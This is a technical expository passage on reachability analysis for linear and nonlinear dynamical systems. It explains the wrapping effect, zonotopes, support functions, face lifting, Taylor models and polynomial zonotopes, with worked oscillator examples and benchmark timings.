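The boxes can still grow when the system has friction. If every state also decays towards the origin at a rate of 0.1, the true set shrinks to 53% of its width in one revolution, yet the boxes grow 286-fold in the limit of small steps. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson treat this as a problem of numerical stability and study it through eigenvalues instead of geometry. In the frictionless example, each step multiplies the state by a rotation matrix, whose eigenvalues have size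 1. It also multiplies the box's half-widths by the matrix of absolute values, with cos θ on the diagonal and sin θ elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is cos θ + sin θ, which exceeds 1, so the box computation is unstable even though the system is not.

Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval methods for differential equations in the 1960s, noticed that naive versions could overestimate badly even on simple problems, and he proposed changing coordinates along the way so that the box turns with the set. If the tool stores a square together with its own pair of axes, a rotation changes only the axes, and no new enclosing box is needed. Rudolf Lohner's 1987 program AWA made these coordinate changes efficient, but they did not eliminate wrapping for systems in general. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, still list it among the main sources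 of overestimation in interval computations, and note that on some problems the bounds become far too wide or the computation breaks down.

### Disturbances and growing descriptions

Most linear models in verification also have a disturbance w from a bounded set W. They take the form x' = Ax + w, where A is a fixed matrix. Without the disturbance, multiplying a state by the matrix exponential

e^(Aτ) = I + Aτ + (Aτ)²/2 + …

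gives the state a time τ later. For the oscillator, e^(Aτ) is the rotation by an angle τ. With the disturbance, a tool can compute a sequence of sets

S_k = e^(Aτ) S_(k−1) ⊕ V

where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum and V contains every displacement that the disturbance can cause during one step, plus a small allowance for approximation error.

The first set, S₀, has to cover all times from 0 to τ so that each later S_k covers the interval from kτ to (k+1)τ. The tool takes the convex hull of the initial set and its image after one step, then enlarges it because curved trajectories can leave the hull. For example, an oscillator state at distance 1 from the origin follows an arc, and the straight line between the arc's endpoints passes up to 1 − cos(τ/2) inside it, which is 0.00125 for τ = 0.1.

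If the tool computes every map and every sum exactly, the engineer can make the error as small as needed by shrinking the time step τ. In the scheme that Althoff and colleagues describe, the allowance in V is proportional to τ². Covering a horizon T takes T/τ steps, so the total error, measured as the Hausdorff distance from the true reachable set, is roughly proportional to τ.

The description of S_k grows at every step because each sum adds new faces. The growth is severe for polytopes stored by their corners. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) gives a lower bound of (2n)^(d−1)/√d on the number of corners that can appear after about n steps in d dimensions. With five variables and a hundred steps, the bound is more than 700 million.

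A tool can keep the size constant by simplifying after each step:

S_k = reduce(e^(Aτ) S_(k−1) ⊕ V)

Here "reduce" encloses the set in a simpler one of fixed size. Every step now takes the same amount of computation, but the error guarantee no longer holds, and smaller steps do not generally make the result more accurate. The most drastic version encloses the set in an upright box, and its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

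Much early work looked for a better way to reduce. One approach uses enclosures that keep touching the true set in a chosen direction, and updates that direction at each step to follow the dynamics. Le Guernic and colleagues found it much better than boxes on their example, but knew of no such algorithm with a bound on its error. For some systems, all the chosen directions also converge towards the same one, so the enclosure is tight on only one side.

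### Shapes that are cheap to map and add

Each step consists of one linear map and one Minkowski sum, so the choice of shape depends largely on how much computation those two operations take. The survey by Althoff and colleagues gives the following orders of growth in the number of dimensions n. The polytopes in the comparison are those generated by n line segments, such as boxes.

| Representation | Linear map | Minkowski sum |
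|---|---|---|
| Polytope, stored as facets | n³ (invertible maps only) | 2ⁿ |
| Polytope, stored as corners | n² · 2ⁿ | n · 4ⁿ |
| Zonotope with n generators | n³ | n |
| Support function in n directions | n³ | n |

To add two ten-dimensional boxes by their corners, 1,024 each, a tool has to form about a million candidate points and discard those that are not corners of the sum. A zonotope avoids this because its definition is already a sum of line segments. It consists of a centre c and generators g₁, …, g_p:

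Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : each αᵢ between −1 and 1 }

To apply a matrix M, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by M. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, and the ten-dimensional sum has just 20 generators.

In *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets*, Althoff and Krogh timed computations with polytopes and zonotopes on random linear systems. A step with polytopes took 0.02 seconds in two dimensions, 1.0 seconds in three and 14.8 seconds in four. In four dimensions, numerical problems often kept the computation from finishing. A step with zonotopes took about a millisecond in all three cases and 5.1 seconds in 1,000 dimensions. The two authors compared accuracy in two and three dimensions, where the zonotope sets were only slightly larger than the polytope sets.

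A support function describes a convex set by how far it extends in a given direction ℓ:

ρ_S(ℓ) = the maximum of ℓ · x over all x in S

The support function of P ⊕ Q in direction ℓ is ρ_P(ℓ) + ρ_Q(ℓ). The support function of MS in direction ℓ is ρ_S(Mᵀℓ), where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, so applying a map only changes the direction in which ρ_S is evaluated. To check that an altitude stays below a limit, the tool needs only one direction and never has to build the set itself. With more directions, the values define the facets of a polytope that contains the set.

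### Two steps with numbers

In this example, the oscillator rotates the state by about 37 degrees per step, with cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6. Each step maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). The starting set is the square with centre (10, 0) and half-width 1, whose generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). V is an upright square of half-width 0.1 centred on the origin. To keep the numbers short, we consider only the end of each step.

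The first step moves the centre to (8, −6) and turns the generators into (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding V appends (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The result is an octagon with four generators. The second step maps all four and appends the generators of V again, which gives a centre of (2.8, −9.6) and six generators:

(0.28, −0.96), (0.96, 0.28), (0.08, −0.06), (0.06, 0.08), (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1)

The half-width in x₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the first entries, 1.48, so the position cannot exceed 2.8 + 1.48 = 4.28. A support function gives the same bound without the list. The direction (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.6) when pulled back one step and (0.28, 0.96) when pulled back two. The starting square contributes 2.8 + 0.28 + 0.96 = 4.04, the earlier disturbance contributes 0.14, and the later one contributes 0.1. Enclosing the set in an upright box at each step would have given a half-width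 of 1.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.2 instead of 1.48.

Suppose the tool may keep only four generators. Antoine Girard's method, also used in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022), scores each generator by the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of those values. The score is zero for a generator parallel to an axis, which a box can enclose without any excess. The method encloses the lowest-scoring generators in a box and uses the box's generators in their place. In this example the two long generators score 0.28, the tilted short ones 0.06, and the upright short ones 0. The method keeps the long ones and adds up the absolute values of the other four, coordinate by coordinate, to obtain the box's generators, (0.24, 0) and (0, 0.24).

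The reduced set is as wide as the unreduced set along both axes, but it extends up to 0.096 beyond it along the diagonals of the small box. The next step rotates that excess and encloses it again. Over the first four steps, the small box that holds the disturbances has half-widths of 0.1, 0.24, 0.436 and 0.710, since each value is 1.4 times the previous one plus 0.1. After four steps, the smallest upright box around the true sum of the disturbances has a half-width of 0.493, so the wrapping effect remains, though reduction has confined it to the small generators.

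### Changing the order of operations

Le Guernic, Girard and Maler traced the trouble to the alternation of the two operations. The sum makes the set more complicated, which forces a simplification, and the map then carries the simplification error into later steps. They separated the two. Writing Φ for e^(Aτ) and expanding the recurrence gives

S_k = Φᵏ S₀ ⊕ Φᵏ⁻¹V ⊕ … ⊕ ΦV ⊕ V

The first term is the starting set after k steps. Each of the others is the effect of a disturbance that acted some number of steps ago. Moving from S_k to S_(k+1) changes the first term and adds one new disturbance term, ΦᵏV, while all the existing disturbance terms stay as they are. The algorithm therefore keeps three sequences, which begin with Z₀ = S₀, V₀ = V and Y₀ = {0}, and repeats four lines:

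1. Z_k = Φ Z_(k−1)
2. Y_k = Y_(k−1) ⊕ V_(k−1)
3. V_k = Φ V_(k−1)
4. S_k = Z_k ⊕ Y_k

Line 1 moves the starting set forward without a sum, so Z_k has as many generators after a thousand steps as at the beginning. Line 2 adds the newest disturbance term to the running total Y. Line 3 prepares the disturbance term for the next step, also without a sum. Line 4 combines the two parts into the set for the current time interval, and no later line uses that set.

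Y is the only part that keeps growing, and the algorithm never applies Φ to it. Simplifying Y adds an error to the total, but no later step rotates, stretches or encloses that error again, so the errors add up instead of compounding.

The upright box around a sum of two sets equals the sum of their upright boxes. A tool can therefore enclose each V_(k−1) in a box before adding it in line 2, enclose Z_k in a box in line 4, and obtain exactly the smallest upright box around S_k. For the rotating square without disturbances, that box is never more than √2 times as wide as the square, and after a full revolution it is the original square again. Disturbances of half-width v at each of 100 steps add about 127v to the box's half-width over one revolution. Enclosing the whole set in an upright box at every step would increase that to about 6,000v.

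The reordering works only if Φ is the same at every step. A disturbance that acted five steps ago then always contributes Φ⁵V, so the tool can reuse the old total. If the matrix changes from step to step, the tool must multiply every past term by the new matrix. It can either store and map the terms separately, which takes more computation with each step, or map their sum, which brings back the wrapping effect.

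For N steps in d dimensions, the zonotope version takes time that grows as N·d³ and memory that grows as N·d². The box version takes about the same time but needs far less memory. In the 2006 experiments, 100 steps of a 100-variable system took about 8 seconds with either version, and 200 variables took a little over two minutes. For 200 variables, the zonotope version used 133 megabytes of memory and the box version used 3.7.

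### Choosing the error in advance

With the reordered algorithm, the engineer must still choose the step size, the number of terms to keep in the matrix exponential and the number of generators. A poor choice gives a loose set, and the engineer can't tell from the output how loose it is. Wetzlinger and colleagues let the engineer specify a maximum Hausdorff distance ε from the true reachable set, and their algorithm chooses all three parameters to meet it.

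The algorithm divides the permitted error into budgets. Some errors, such as the allowance for curved trajectories, affect only a single time interval. Others accumulate because they enter the running total of disturbances. The algorithm lets the accumulated error rise in proportion to elapsed time, so a step of length Δt may use a share proportional to Δt. The error a step adds falls with Δt², so if the algorithm keeps halving the step, the error must eventually fit the budget. This argument requires an algorithm free of wrapping. If each step mapped the previous set again, the error per step would no longer fall faster than the step length, and halving might never be enough. A separate budget covers the error from reducing the number of generators, and the algorithm can skip the reduction if that budget is too small.

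Knowing the error also makes it possible to prove a system unsafe. If the over-approximation extends at most ε beyond the reachable set, shrinking it by ε on all sides leaves an under-approximation. If that smaller set overlaps the unsafe set, the system can reach an unsafe state. The verification algorithm starts with an error bound estimated from simulations and tightens it until the larger set avoids the unsafe states or the smaller one overlaps them. If some variable has no uncertainty, the reachable set is flat, so the under-approximation is empty and the method cannot prove the system unsafe.

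On ten benchmarks with 48 to 1,000 variables, the algorithm verified all eight safe cases and falsified both unsafe ones, taking 1.7 to 191 seconds for each. Tools that experts had tuned by hand were often faster. On a clamped beam with 200 variables and a varying load, JuliaReach took 12 seconds and the automatic algorithm took 144. These comparisons are rough because the other tools' times came from an earlier competition. The algorithm also proved in 64 seconds that a car following a planned path would avoid the road boundary and six other vehicles, despite disturbances and measurement errors. That proof modeled the car as a linear point mass, whereas the benchmark uses a nonlinear vehicle model. *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wetzlinger, 2024) reports automatic verification and falsification of linear systems up to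 orders of magnitude faster than comparable methods.

### From 28 variables to a billion

The 28-variable helicopter, on which Flow*'s set became about 26 times wider in each dimension, is also a standard example for SpaceEx, a tool based on support functions. SpaceEx can adjust its time step to meet an error bound in directions the user selects. Its running times on larger models suggest that 28 variables are no longer many for a linear system. In the comparison by Wetzlinger and colleagues, SpaceEx took 1.8 seconds on a 48-variable model of a hospital building and 49 seconds on a 270-variable model of an International Space Station module.

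Beyond a few thousand variables, the matrix exponential becomes the obstacle. It is usually dense even when A consists mostly of zeros, and storing it would take eight terabytes for a million variables and eight million terabytes for a billion. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, avoid computing most of it. If the requirement concerns one quantity ℓ · x, such as the temperature at one point, a tool needs only the vector ℓᵀe^(At), which it can obtain by simulating y' = Aᵀy from y(0) = ℓ. For a billion variables, that vector fits in eight gigabytes.

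The simulation is fast only if A is sparse. In a heat-flow model on a three-dimensional mesh, each point exchanges heat with at most six neighbours, so each row of A has at most seven nonzero entries. Bak and colleagues use Krylov methods, which approximate the solution by a combination of the vectors ℓ, Aᵀℓ, (Aᵀ)²ℓ and so on. Computing each new vector takes one multiplication by a sparse matrix. By itself, the method checks safety only at specific time steps, not between them. It would not scale to a billion variables if they all interacted, or if the requirement involved all of them.

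A proof can also involve many variables but cover little uncertainty. In the heat benchmark that the yearly competition took from this work, one region of a block starts at a uniform temperature between 0.9 and 1.1 and everything else starts at zero, so the initial set is a line segment however fine the mesh. Because the system is linear and has no inputs, we can simulate it once with the region starting at temperature 1, then scale the result by every factor from 0.9 to 1.1 to get the whole reachable set at each simulated time. The hard parts are handling the large matrix and covering the times between steps. The quadrotor has only twelve variables, but six of them are independently uncertain.

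### Linear systems in the 2026 competition

Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 comparison's results for linear systems separately. Two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, took part in this category. In the heat benchmark, the tools have to compute the highest temperature at the centre of the block to within a small tolerance such as 0.0001. CORA solved it for 1,000 variables in 3 seconds, for 8,000 in 22 seconds and for 125,000 in about 20 minutes, using Krylov methods for the two larger models. JuliaReach solved the 125,000-variable version in 53 minutes, but only at discrete times. Neither tool returned a result for a million variables.

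The clamped beam has very little damping, like the oscillator, and its largest version has 2,000 variables. A load between 9,900 and 10,100 pulls one end, and the velocity at a point 70% of the way along must stay below 76. When the load was unknown but constant, JuliaReach proved this in under 4 seconds. When the load could vary arbitrarily, the proof took 869 seconds and needed steps of 10⁻⁹, which means ten million steps for a horizon of 0.01. When JuliaReach checked the same varying load only at discrete times, it took 6.5 seconds and used steps about a thousand times longer. Most of the 869 seconds was therefore spent covering what the load might do between those times. CORA's automatic algorithm took 37 seconds for the constant load and 68 for the varying one.

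Developers usually tune their tools to known benchmarks, so the organisers also generated random systems that the developers could not see in advance, with unsafe sets placed close to the reachable sets. CORA solved all six systems, which had 10 to 5,000 variables, in under 50 seconds each. JuliaReach, which used a simple loop that halved the step after each inconclusive attempt, had no result for the three largest. CORA's times are good evidence that tools can verify linear systems without an expert, though the test systems were a favourable class. The generator gave every system eigenvalues with real parts between −5 and −1, so the effects of starting states and past disturbances die away much faster than in a lightly damped system.

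Performance drops when a system switches between linear modes, because each mode has its own matrix and the reordering applies only within a mode. In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a target and, if it has to abort, must drift past without a collision. When the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, JuliaReach verified the mission in 1.2 seconds and CORA in 11 seconds. When it could come at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA needed 239 seconds and JuliaReach had no result. The abort can then begin in any of many time intervals. CORA merges the sets of states from those intervals before continuing, and any extra states added by the merger become part of the starting set for the next mode. A nonlinear system has the same difficulty at every step, because its best linear approximation changes as the state moves. Its reachable sets also bend.

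## An oscillator enclosed in polyhedra: pushing the faces through the dynamics

The Van der Pol oscillator is a common test for reachability tools because it has only two variables, yet its reachable sets bend. It dates from the 1920s, when it described an electrical circuit, and it obeys

x' = y,  y' = (1 − x²)y − x

The term −x pulls the state back like a spring. The term (1 − x²)y adds energy while x is between −1 and 1 and removes it outside that range, so trajectories settle onto a closed loop called a limit cycle. The product x²y means that no single matrix carries every state forward by one step, so the reordering used for linear systems can't be used here.

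### Moving each face

In the 1990s Mark Greenstreet, and then Thao Dang and Oded Maler, worked out how to advance a polyhedron by looking only at its surface, a technique called face lifting. A trajectory can leave the polyhedron only through a face. If a tool bounds the speed at which states on a face move outwards, and moves the face outwards at least that fast, no trajectory can cross the face. When every state on a face is moving inwards, the outward speed is negative and the face can move inwards too.

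This example uses the box with x from 1.2 to 1.4 and y from 2.2 to 2.4, and a time step of 0.01. The speeds along each face rise or fall steadily, so their extremes are at the corners.

| Face | Outward speeds on the face | Highest outward speed | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, x = 1.4 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.424 |
| Left, x = 1.2 | −2.4 to −2.2 | −2.2 | 1.222 |
| Top, y = 2.4 | −3.704 to −2.256 | −2.256 | 2.3774 |
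| Bottom, y = 2.2 | 2.168 to 3.512 | 3.512 | 2.1649 |

The new box measures 0.202 by 0.2126, so its area has grown by about 7%, but the true set loses about 0.7% of its area during the step. The true set's area changes at a relative rate equal to the average of ∂x'/∂x + ∂y'/∂y = 1 − x², which is −0.69 over the box.

Most of the difference comes from the top and bottom faces. States at the right end of the bottom face fall at 3.512, and those at the left end at 2.168. The true edge therefore tilts, but the face of an upright box has to stay level and follow the fastest state. If the box outgrew the true set by the same 8% at every step, its area would be about 2,400 times too large after 100 steps. Replacing one step of 0.01 with ten steps of 0.001 would still make the area about 7% too large, again because of the wrapping effect.

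### Bounding the speed over the whole step

The table bounds each speed only at the face's starting position, which is not enough for a proof. The state that starts at (1.4, 2.2) speeds up as it falls, and at time 0.01 it is about 0.0006 below the new bottom face. The state that starts at (1.2, 2.2) ends up about 0.0001 to the left of the new left face. Both end states are therefore reachable but lie outside the new box.

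A rigorous step has to bound the speed over the whole region that a face sweeps through. That region is not known in advance, so the tool tries a larger box and checks that no trajectory leaves it during the step. Suppose the trial box spans x from 1.2 to 1.43 and y from 2.16 to 2.4. Everywhere in this box, x' is between 2.16 and 2.4, and y' is between −3.94 and −2.15. At those speeds, no state from the original box can get above x = 1.424 or below y = 2.1606 within the step. Both limits are inside the trial box, so no trajectory can leave it before time 0.01. If the check had failed, the tool would have tried a larger box or a shorter step.

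The tool can now bound the speed near each face. The bottom face stays within the strip between y = 2.16 and y = 2.2, where y decreases at a rate of at most 3.73, so the tool moves the face to y = 2.1627. The same calculation moves the top face to y = 2.3776, the left face to x = 1.2216 and the right face to x = 1.424. The resulting box is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, and its area is 8.7% larger than that of the original box.

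With more variables, finding the highest speed on a face becomes a separate optimisation problem. In their survey, Althoff and colleagues judge that face lifting typically has no advantage over later methods based on linear or polynomial approximations. Face lifting reduces an n-dimensional problem to an (n − 1)-dimensional one, but the tool has to follow many separate pieces of the surface.

### Polyhedral flow pipes

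Alongkrit Chutinan and Bruce Krogh's method instead divides time into intervals and encloses all the states reached during each interval in one polyhedron. The sequence of polyhedra is called a flow pipe.

To build one segment, the tool simulates the corners of the initial set to the start and end of the interval and takes the convex hull of the resulting points. It keeps the directions of the hull's faces but discards their positions. For each direction ℓ, it then finds

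the maximum of ℓ · ξ(t, x₀) over all x₀ in X₀ and all t in the interval

and places the face there. This gives the tightest polyhedron with those face directions.

The optimisation is necessary because the hull of the simulated corners can miss reachable states. In the Van der Pol example, the top corners of the box end the step near (1.224, 2.377) and (1.424, 2.363). The state that starts midway between these corners, at (1.3, 2.4), ends about 0.00024 above the line joining their final positions.

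Each segment is computed directly from the initial set, so the error in one segment does not carry into the next. But every trial point requires a simulation from time zero, so later segments take longer to compute. The optimiser must also find the global maximum. If it stops at a lower local maximum, it places the face too far in and the proof is invalid. Over a long horizon, the image of the initial set can bend so far that even its tightest convex enclosure is loose.

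### Five sources of error

Several errors contribute to the excess area, and each has its own remedy. The error sizes below are for the single step from the Van der Pol box.

| Source | Size in the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Time step: the first-order formula ignores changes in speed | 0.0006 at the bottom face | Shorter steps or higher-order formulas |
| Linearisation: a linear model leaves out the curvature of the dynamics | Up to 0.0007 in y | Smaller sets or polynomial models |
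| Convexity: the hull fills in dents in the true set | 0.0002 at the bottom edge | Smaller sets or non-convex shapes |
| Too few faces: the faces cannot follow the set's edges | 0.013 at the lower left corner | More faces or better directions |
| Re-enclosure: the next step starts from the enlarged set | None yet, but it compounds at every step | Fewer simplifications or shapes that move with the set |

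The shortage of suitable faces matters most here. If the faces could tilt, the tightest convex enclosure of the true set would have 0.6% less area than the original box instead of 7% more.

The errors from linearisation and convexity both come from the quadratic terms of the dynamics. The bottom edge of the true set bends upwards in the middle because y' is a curved function of x. The depth of this dent grows with the square of the edge's length, so halving the box's width in x cuts the depth to a quarter. Shorter time steps do not help, because the set bends just as much over a given time however many steps the tool takes.

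### How many faces

A disc shows how accuracy depends on the number of faces. If a regular polygon with k sides is drawn around a disc of radius 1, its corners are 1/cos(π/k) from the centre. The corners overshoot the radius by 41% for a square, 8.2% for 8 sides, 2.0% for 16 and 0.5% for 32. Doubling the number of sides reduces the error to about a quarter.

More dimensions make accuracy much more expensive. A flat face touching a ball of radius 1 is at a distance √(1 + r²), or about 1 + r²/2, from the centre at a point r away from where it touches. To keep the overshoot below ε, the face can extend only as far as r = √(2ε). In n dimensions the face covers a patch whose area is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, so the number of faces needed to surround the ball grows as

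ε^(−(n−1)/2)

The same rate holds for smooth convex bodies in general. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many faces in two dimensions, 316 times as many in six, and 316,000 times as many in twelve, the dimension of the quadrotor's state.

A polyhedron needs fewer faces if their directions are well chosen. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* reports that adding redundant constraints, which are faces that cut nothing off the set at first, can dramatically reduce the error even for quite large systems. As the set tilts, these faces start to cut off corners that an upright box would keep.

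A computer can store a zonotope without listing its faces. In six dimensions, a zonotope with 50 generators can have more than two million faces, but it is stored as 51 vectors. This makes zonotopes practical for nonlinear systems if a tool can replace each step with a linear map and a Minkowski sum.

### Linearising the dynamics and bounding the remainder

Conservative linearisation approximates the dynamics near the current set by a linear function and preserves the guarantee by adding a bound on the approximation error. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) describes a version that uses zonotopes.

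For a system without inputs, the tool expands each component of f around a point z* near the centre of the states expected during the step. Taylor's theorem gives

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*) · (z − z*) + ½ (z − z*)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) (z − z*)

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is an unknown point between z* and z. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. The equation is exact, so if the tool bounds the remainder over every possible z and ξ, the linear part plus that bound contains the true rate of change.

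For the Van der Pol oscillator, x' = y is already linear and has no remainder. The second derivatives of y' are −2y with respect to x twice, −2x with respect to x and y, and zero with respect to y twice. Over the guessed box from the face-lifting step, their absolute values are at most 4.8, 2.86 and 0. States in that box differ from its centre by at most 0.115 in x and 0.12 in y, so the remainder is at most

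½ (4.8 × 0.115² + 2 × 2.86 × 0.115 × 0.12) ≈ 0.071

The tool treats this remainder as an unknown disturbance between −0.071 and 0.071 that acts on y'. The linear part turns the original box into a slightly tilted parallelogram with about 0.7% less area. The disturbance then extends the parallelogram by up to 0.0007 above and below, which increases the area by 0.7%. The resulting enclosure's area is within about 0.1% of the original box's, whereas the upright box with guaranteed bounds was 8.7% larger.

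An earlier linearisation method applied the largest remainder in any coordinate to every coordinate. In this example it would also have added a disturbance of 0.071 to x' = y, which is linear and so has no remainder. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss bound the remainder in each coordinate separately, which matters most when a small error in one variable has a large effect on the others.

The calculation is circular because bounding the remainder requires the reachable set, which itself depends on the remainder. The 2008 algorithm fixes in advance how much the error may enlarge the set during the step. It adds that allowance to the reachable set of the linear system and computes the remainder over the enlarged set. If the remainder stays within what the allowance permits, the step is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the set in two and tries again with each half.

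### Splitting and its cost

Splitting works because the remainder scales with the square of the set's width. To reduce the remainder tenfold, the tool has to make the pieces √10 ≈ 3.2 times narrower. If every direction contributes to the curvature, this takes (√10)ⁿ pieces in n dimensions, which is ten in two dimensions, a thousand in six and a million in twelve.

Splitting the box along the right variable can save much of that effort. Over the starting Van der Pol box alone, the same formula bounds the remainder by 0.052. Halving the range of x reduces the bound to 0.020, while halving the range of y reduces it only to 0.038, so a tool that compares the two options would split x first.

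Splitting a zonotope is simple but can be inefficient. The tool takes one generator g and makes two zonotopes centred at c − g/2 and c + g/2, each with g/2 in place of g and all the other generators unchanged. Suppose the generators are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), so that the half-width in x is 1.9. Splitting the first generator leaves two pieces with half-widths of 1.4 rather than 0.95, half the original, and they overlap heavily. Reducing the number of generators before the split makes the overlap smaller but also enlarges the set.

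An older approach splits the state space, rather than the reachable set, into a fixed grid of cubes. Each cube has its own linear model and error bound, so the nonlinear system becomes a hybrid system that switches models at the cube walls. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, and one reachable set may enter many neighbouring cubes at once. To avoid cutting the set at arbitrary walls, a later version builds a single region around the current set and computes with that region's linear model until the set is about to leave. It then undoes the last step and builds a new region there.

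### Taylor models

Polynomials can represent the curvature that a linear model omits. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed the approach, and Flow* and JuliaReach use it for nonlinear systems.

In the Van der Pol example, every starting state has the form

x₀ = 1.3 + 0.1a,  y₀ = 2.3 + 0.1b

with a and b between −1 and 1. A Taylor model for the state at time 0.01 is

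x = 1.323 + 0.1a + 0.001b + [−0.0002, −0.0001]
y = 2.27113 − 0.00698a + 0.09931b − 0.00023a² − 0.00026ab − 0.00001a²b + [−0.0009, −0.0004]

The polynomial comes from a first-order step in time, and the intervals cover everything that step leaves out. The term −0.00698a tilts the set and −0.00023a² bends it. Each polynomial describes how the final state depends on the starting state, so together they preserve the fact that a large x goes with a slightly lower y, which an axis-aligned box would lose.

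Higher powers of time give a tighter interval. To find a valid one, tools typically guess an interval, substitute the Taylor model into the integral form of the differential equation,

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

and check whether the resulting interval lies inside the guess. If it does not, they widen the guess and repeat. This is the same kind of check as for the guessed box in face lifting, but here the interval only has to cover the small error of the polynomial.

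The tool continues with polynomials in the same a and b at the next step. The main limitation is the number of terms. A polynomial of degree 4 can have 15 terms in two variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. Tools therefore move small terms into the interval, and wrapping enlarges that interval as the computation continues.

### Polynomial zonotopes

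A polynomial zonotope represents the same kind of curved set with a list of generators. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope can also multiply generators by powers and products of shared factors. In the Van der Pol example, the generator (0.1, −0.00698) is multiplied by a, (0.001, 0.09931) by b, and (0, −0.00023) by a². Generators with independent factors represent the error interval. Althoff and colleagues point out that polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can describe the same sets, but adding two sets is simpler with polynomial zonotopes.

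Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate the benefit of shared factors with the system x' = −x + x², starting anywhere between −1 and 1. With a time step of 1 and before the remaining error terms, their method gives the final state as

0.368a + 0.632a²

with a between −1 and 1. Both terms contain the same a, so the state lies between −0.054 and 1. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a². It has to replace a² by an independent number between 0 and 1, which allows combinations that cannot occur, such as a = −1 with a² = 0. The resulting range, from −0.368 to 1, is 30% wider after a single step.

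The sparse form stores only the terms that occur. An earlier form stored a generator for every possible term up to a chosen degree. For a set with 20 factors and degree 10, that meant 30,045,015 generators, even if the set needed only one.

The algorithm expands the dynamics to second order or higher and bounds the remainder over the whole time step. It takes the previous step's remainder as a first guess and enlarges the guess until the computed remainder fits inside it, which took one to three rounds in the benchmarks. After each step, it encloses the smallest generators in a box, which turns shared factors into independent ones and loses some information about how variables depend on each other. When the independent part becomes too large, the algorithm gives it new shared factors so that later steps can at least track how that uncertainty propagates.

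Kochdumper and Althoff compared three set representations on two systems. One representation was the quadratic zonotope, a polynomial zonotope limited to second-degree terms. The first system was the Van der Pol oscillator, with x starting between 1.23 and 1.57 and y between 2.34 and 2.46. The aim was to prove its limit cycle stable without splitting the sets. The second system was an eleven-variable drivetrain, for which the tools could split the sets. Its engine torque had to be at least 59 newton-metres from 1.5 seconds onwards.

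| Representation | Van der Pol, no splitting | Drivetrain, splitting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 9.3 s, not proved | 221 s, proved with splitting |
| Quadratic zonotopes | 13.4 s, not proved | 93 s, proved with splitting |
| Sparse polynomial zonotopes | 16.5 s, proved | 15 s, proved without splitting |

When each method follows a single set, the curved representation takes 77% longer than ordinary zonotopes, but it becomes the fastest once the others have to split their sets. The drivetrain's dynamics are linear within each mode, and the nonlinearity comes from how the method handles switches between modes. A further test on a gene network with uncertain inputs took 6 seconds for 12 variables and 122 seconds for 48.

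Mode switches are still difficult to handle when the sets are curved. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) combines polynomial generators with generators that depend on the mode, so a single object can represent curved sets from several modes.

### Choosing the settings automatically

These methods need the same kinds of settings as those for linear systems, but the best step size is harder to find. Longer steps cover a larger region and leave a larger remainder, but shorter steps require more simplifications, each of which adds an error.

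Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, describe their method as the first to tune all the settings of reachability analysis for nonlinear systems. It adjusts them at every step without repeating earlier steps. For example, it stops adding terms to a series when the next term makes almost no difference. To simplify a zonotope, it removes as many generators as it can while keeping a bound on the resulting Hausdorff distance below a fixed fraction of the set's size. The method computed tight enclosures on many benchmarks without manual tuning.

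Unlike the algorithm for linear systems, the one for nonlinear systems does not let the engineer specify the total error in advance. Limiting the error of each step is not enough, because the nonlinear dynamics can magnify it later. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, note that no algorithm for nonlinear systems avoids wrapping entirely. Linear systems permit simpler rules for choosing the time step. The algorithm in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) remains sound whatever steps it chooses, and doubles the step whenever the previous four needed no reduction.

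### Polynomials fitted to the whole set

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at its expansion point, but a reachability tool needs one that is accurate across the whole set. The difference matters for functions such as the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

which many neural networks use. The sigmoid is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers iπ and −iπ. Its Taylor series around zero therefore converges only for x between −π and π. On the interval from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 4 is wrong by up to 0.82, one of degree 8 by up to 2.1 and one of degree 32 by up to 700.

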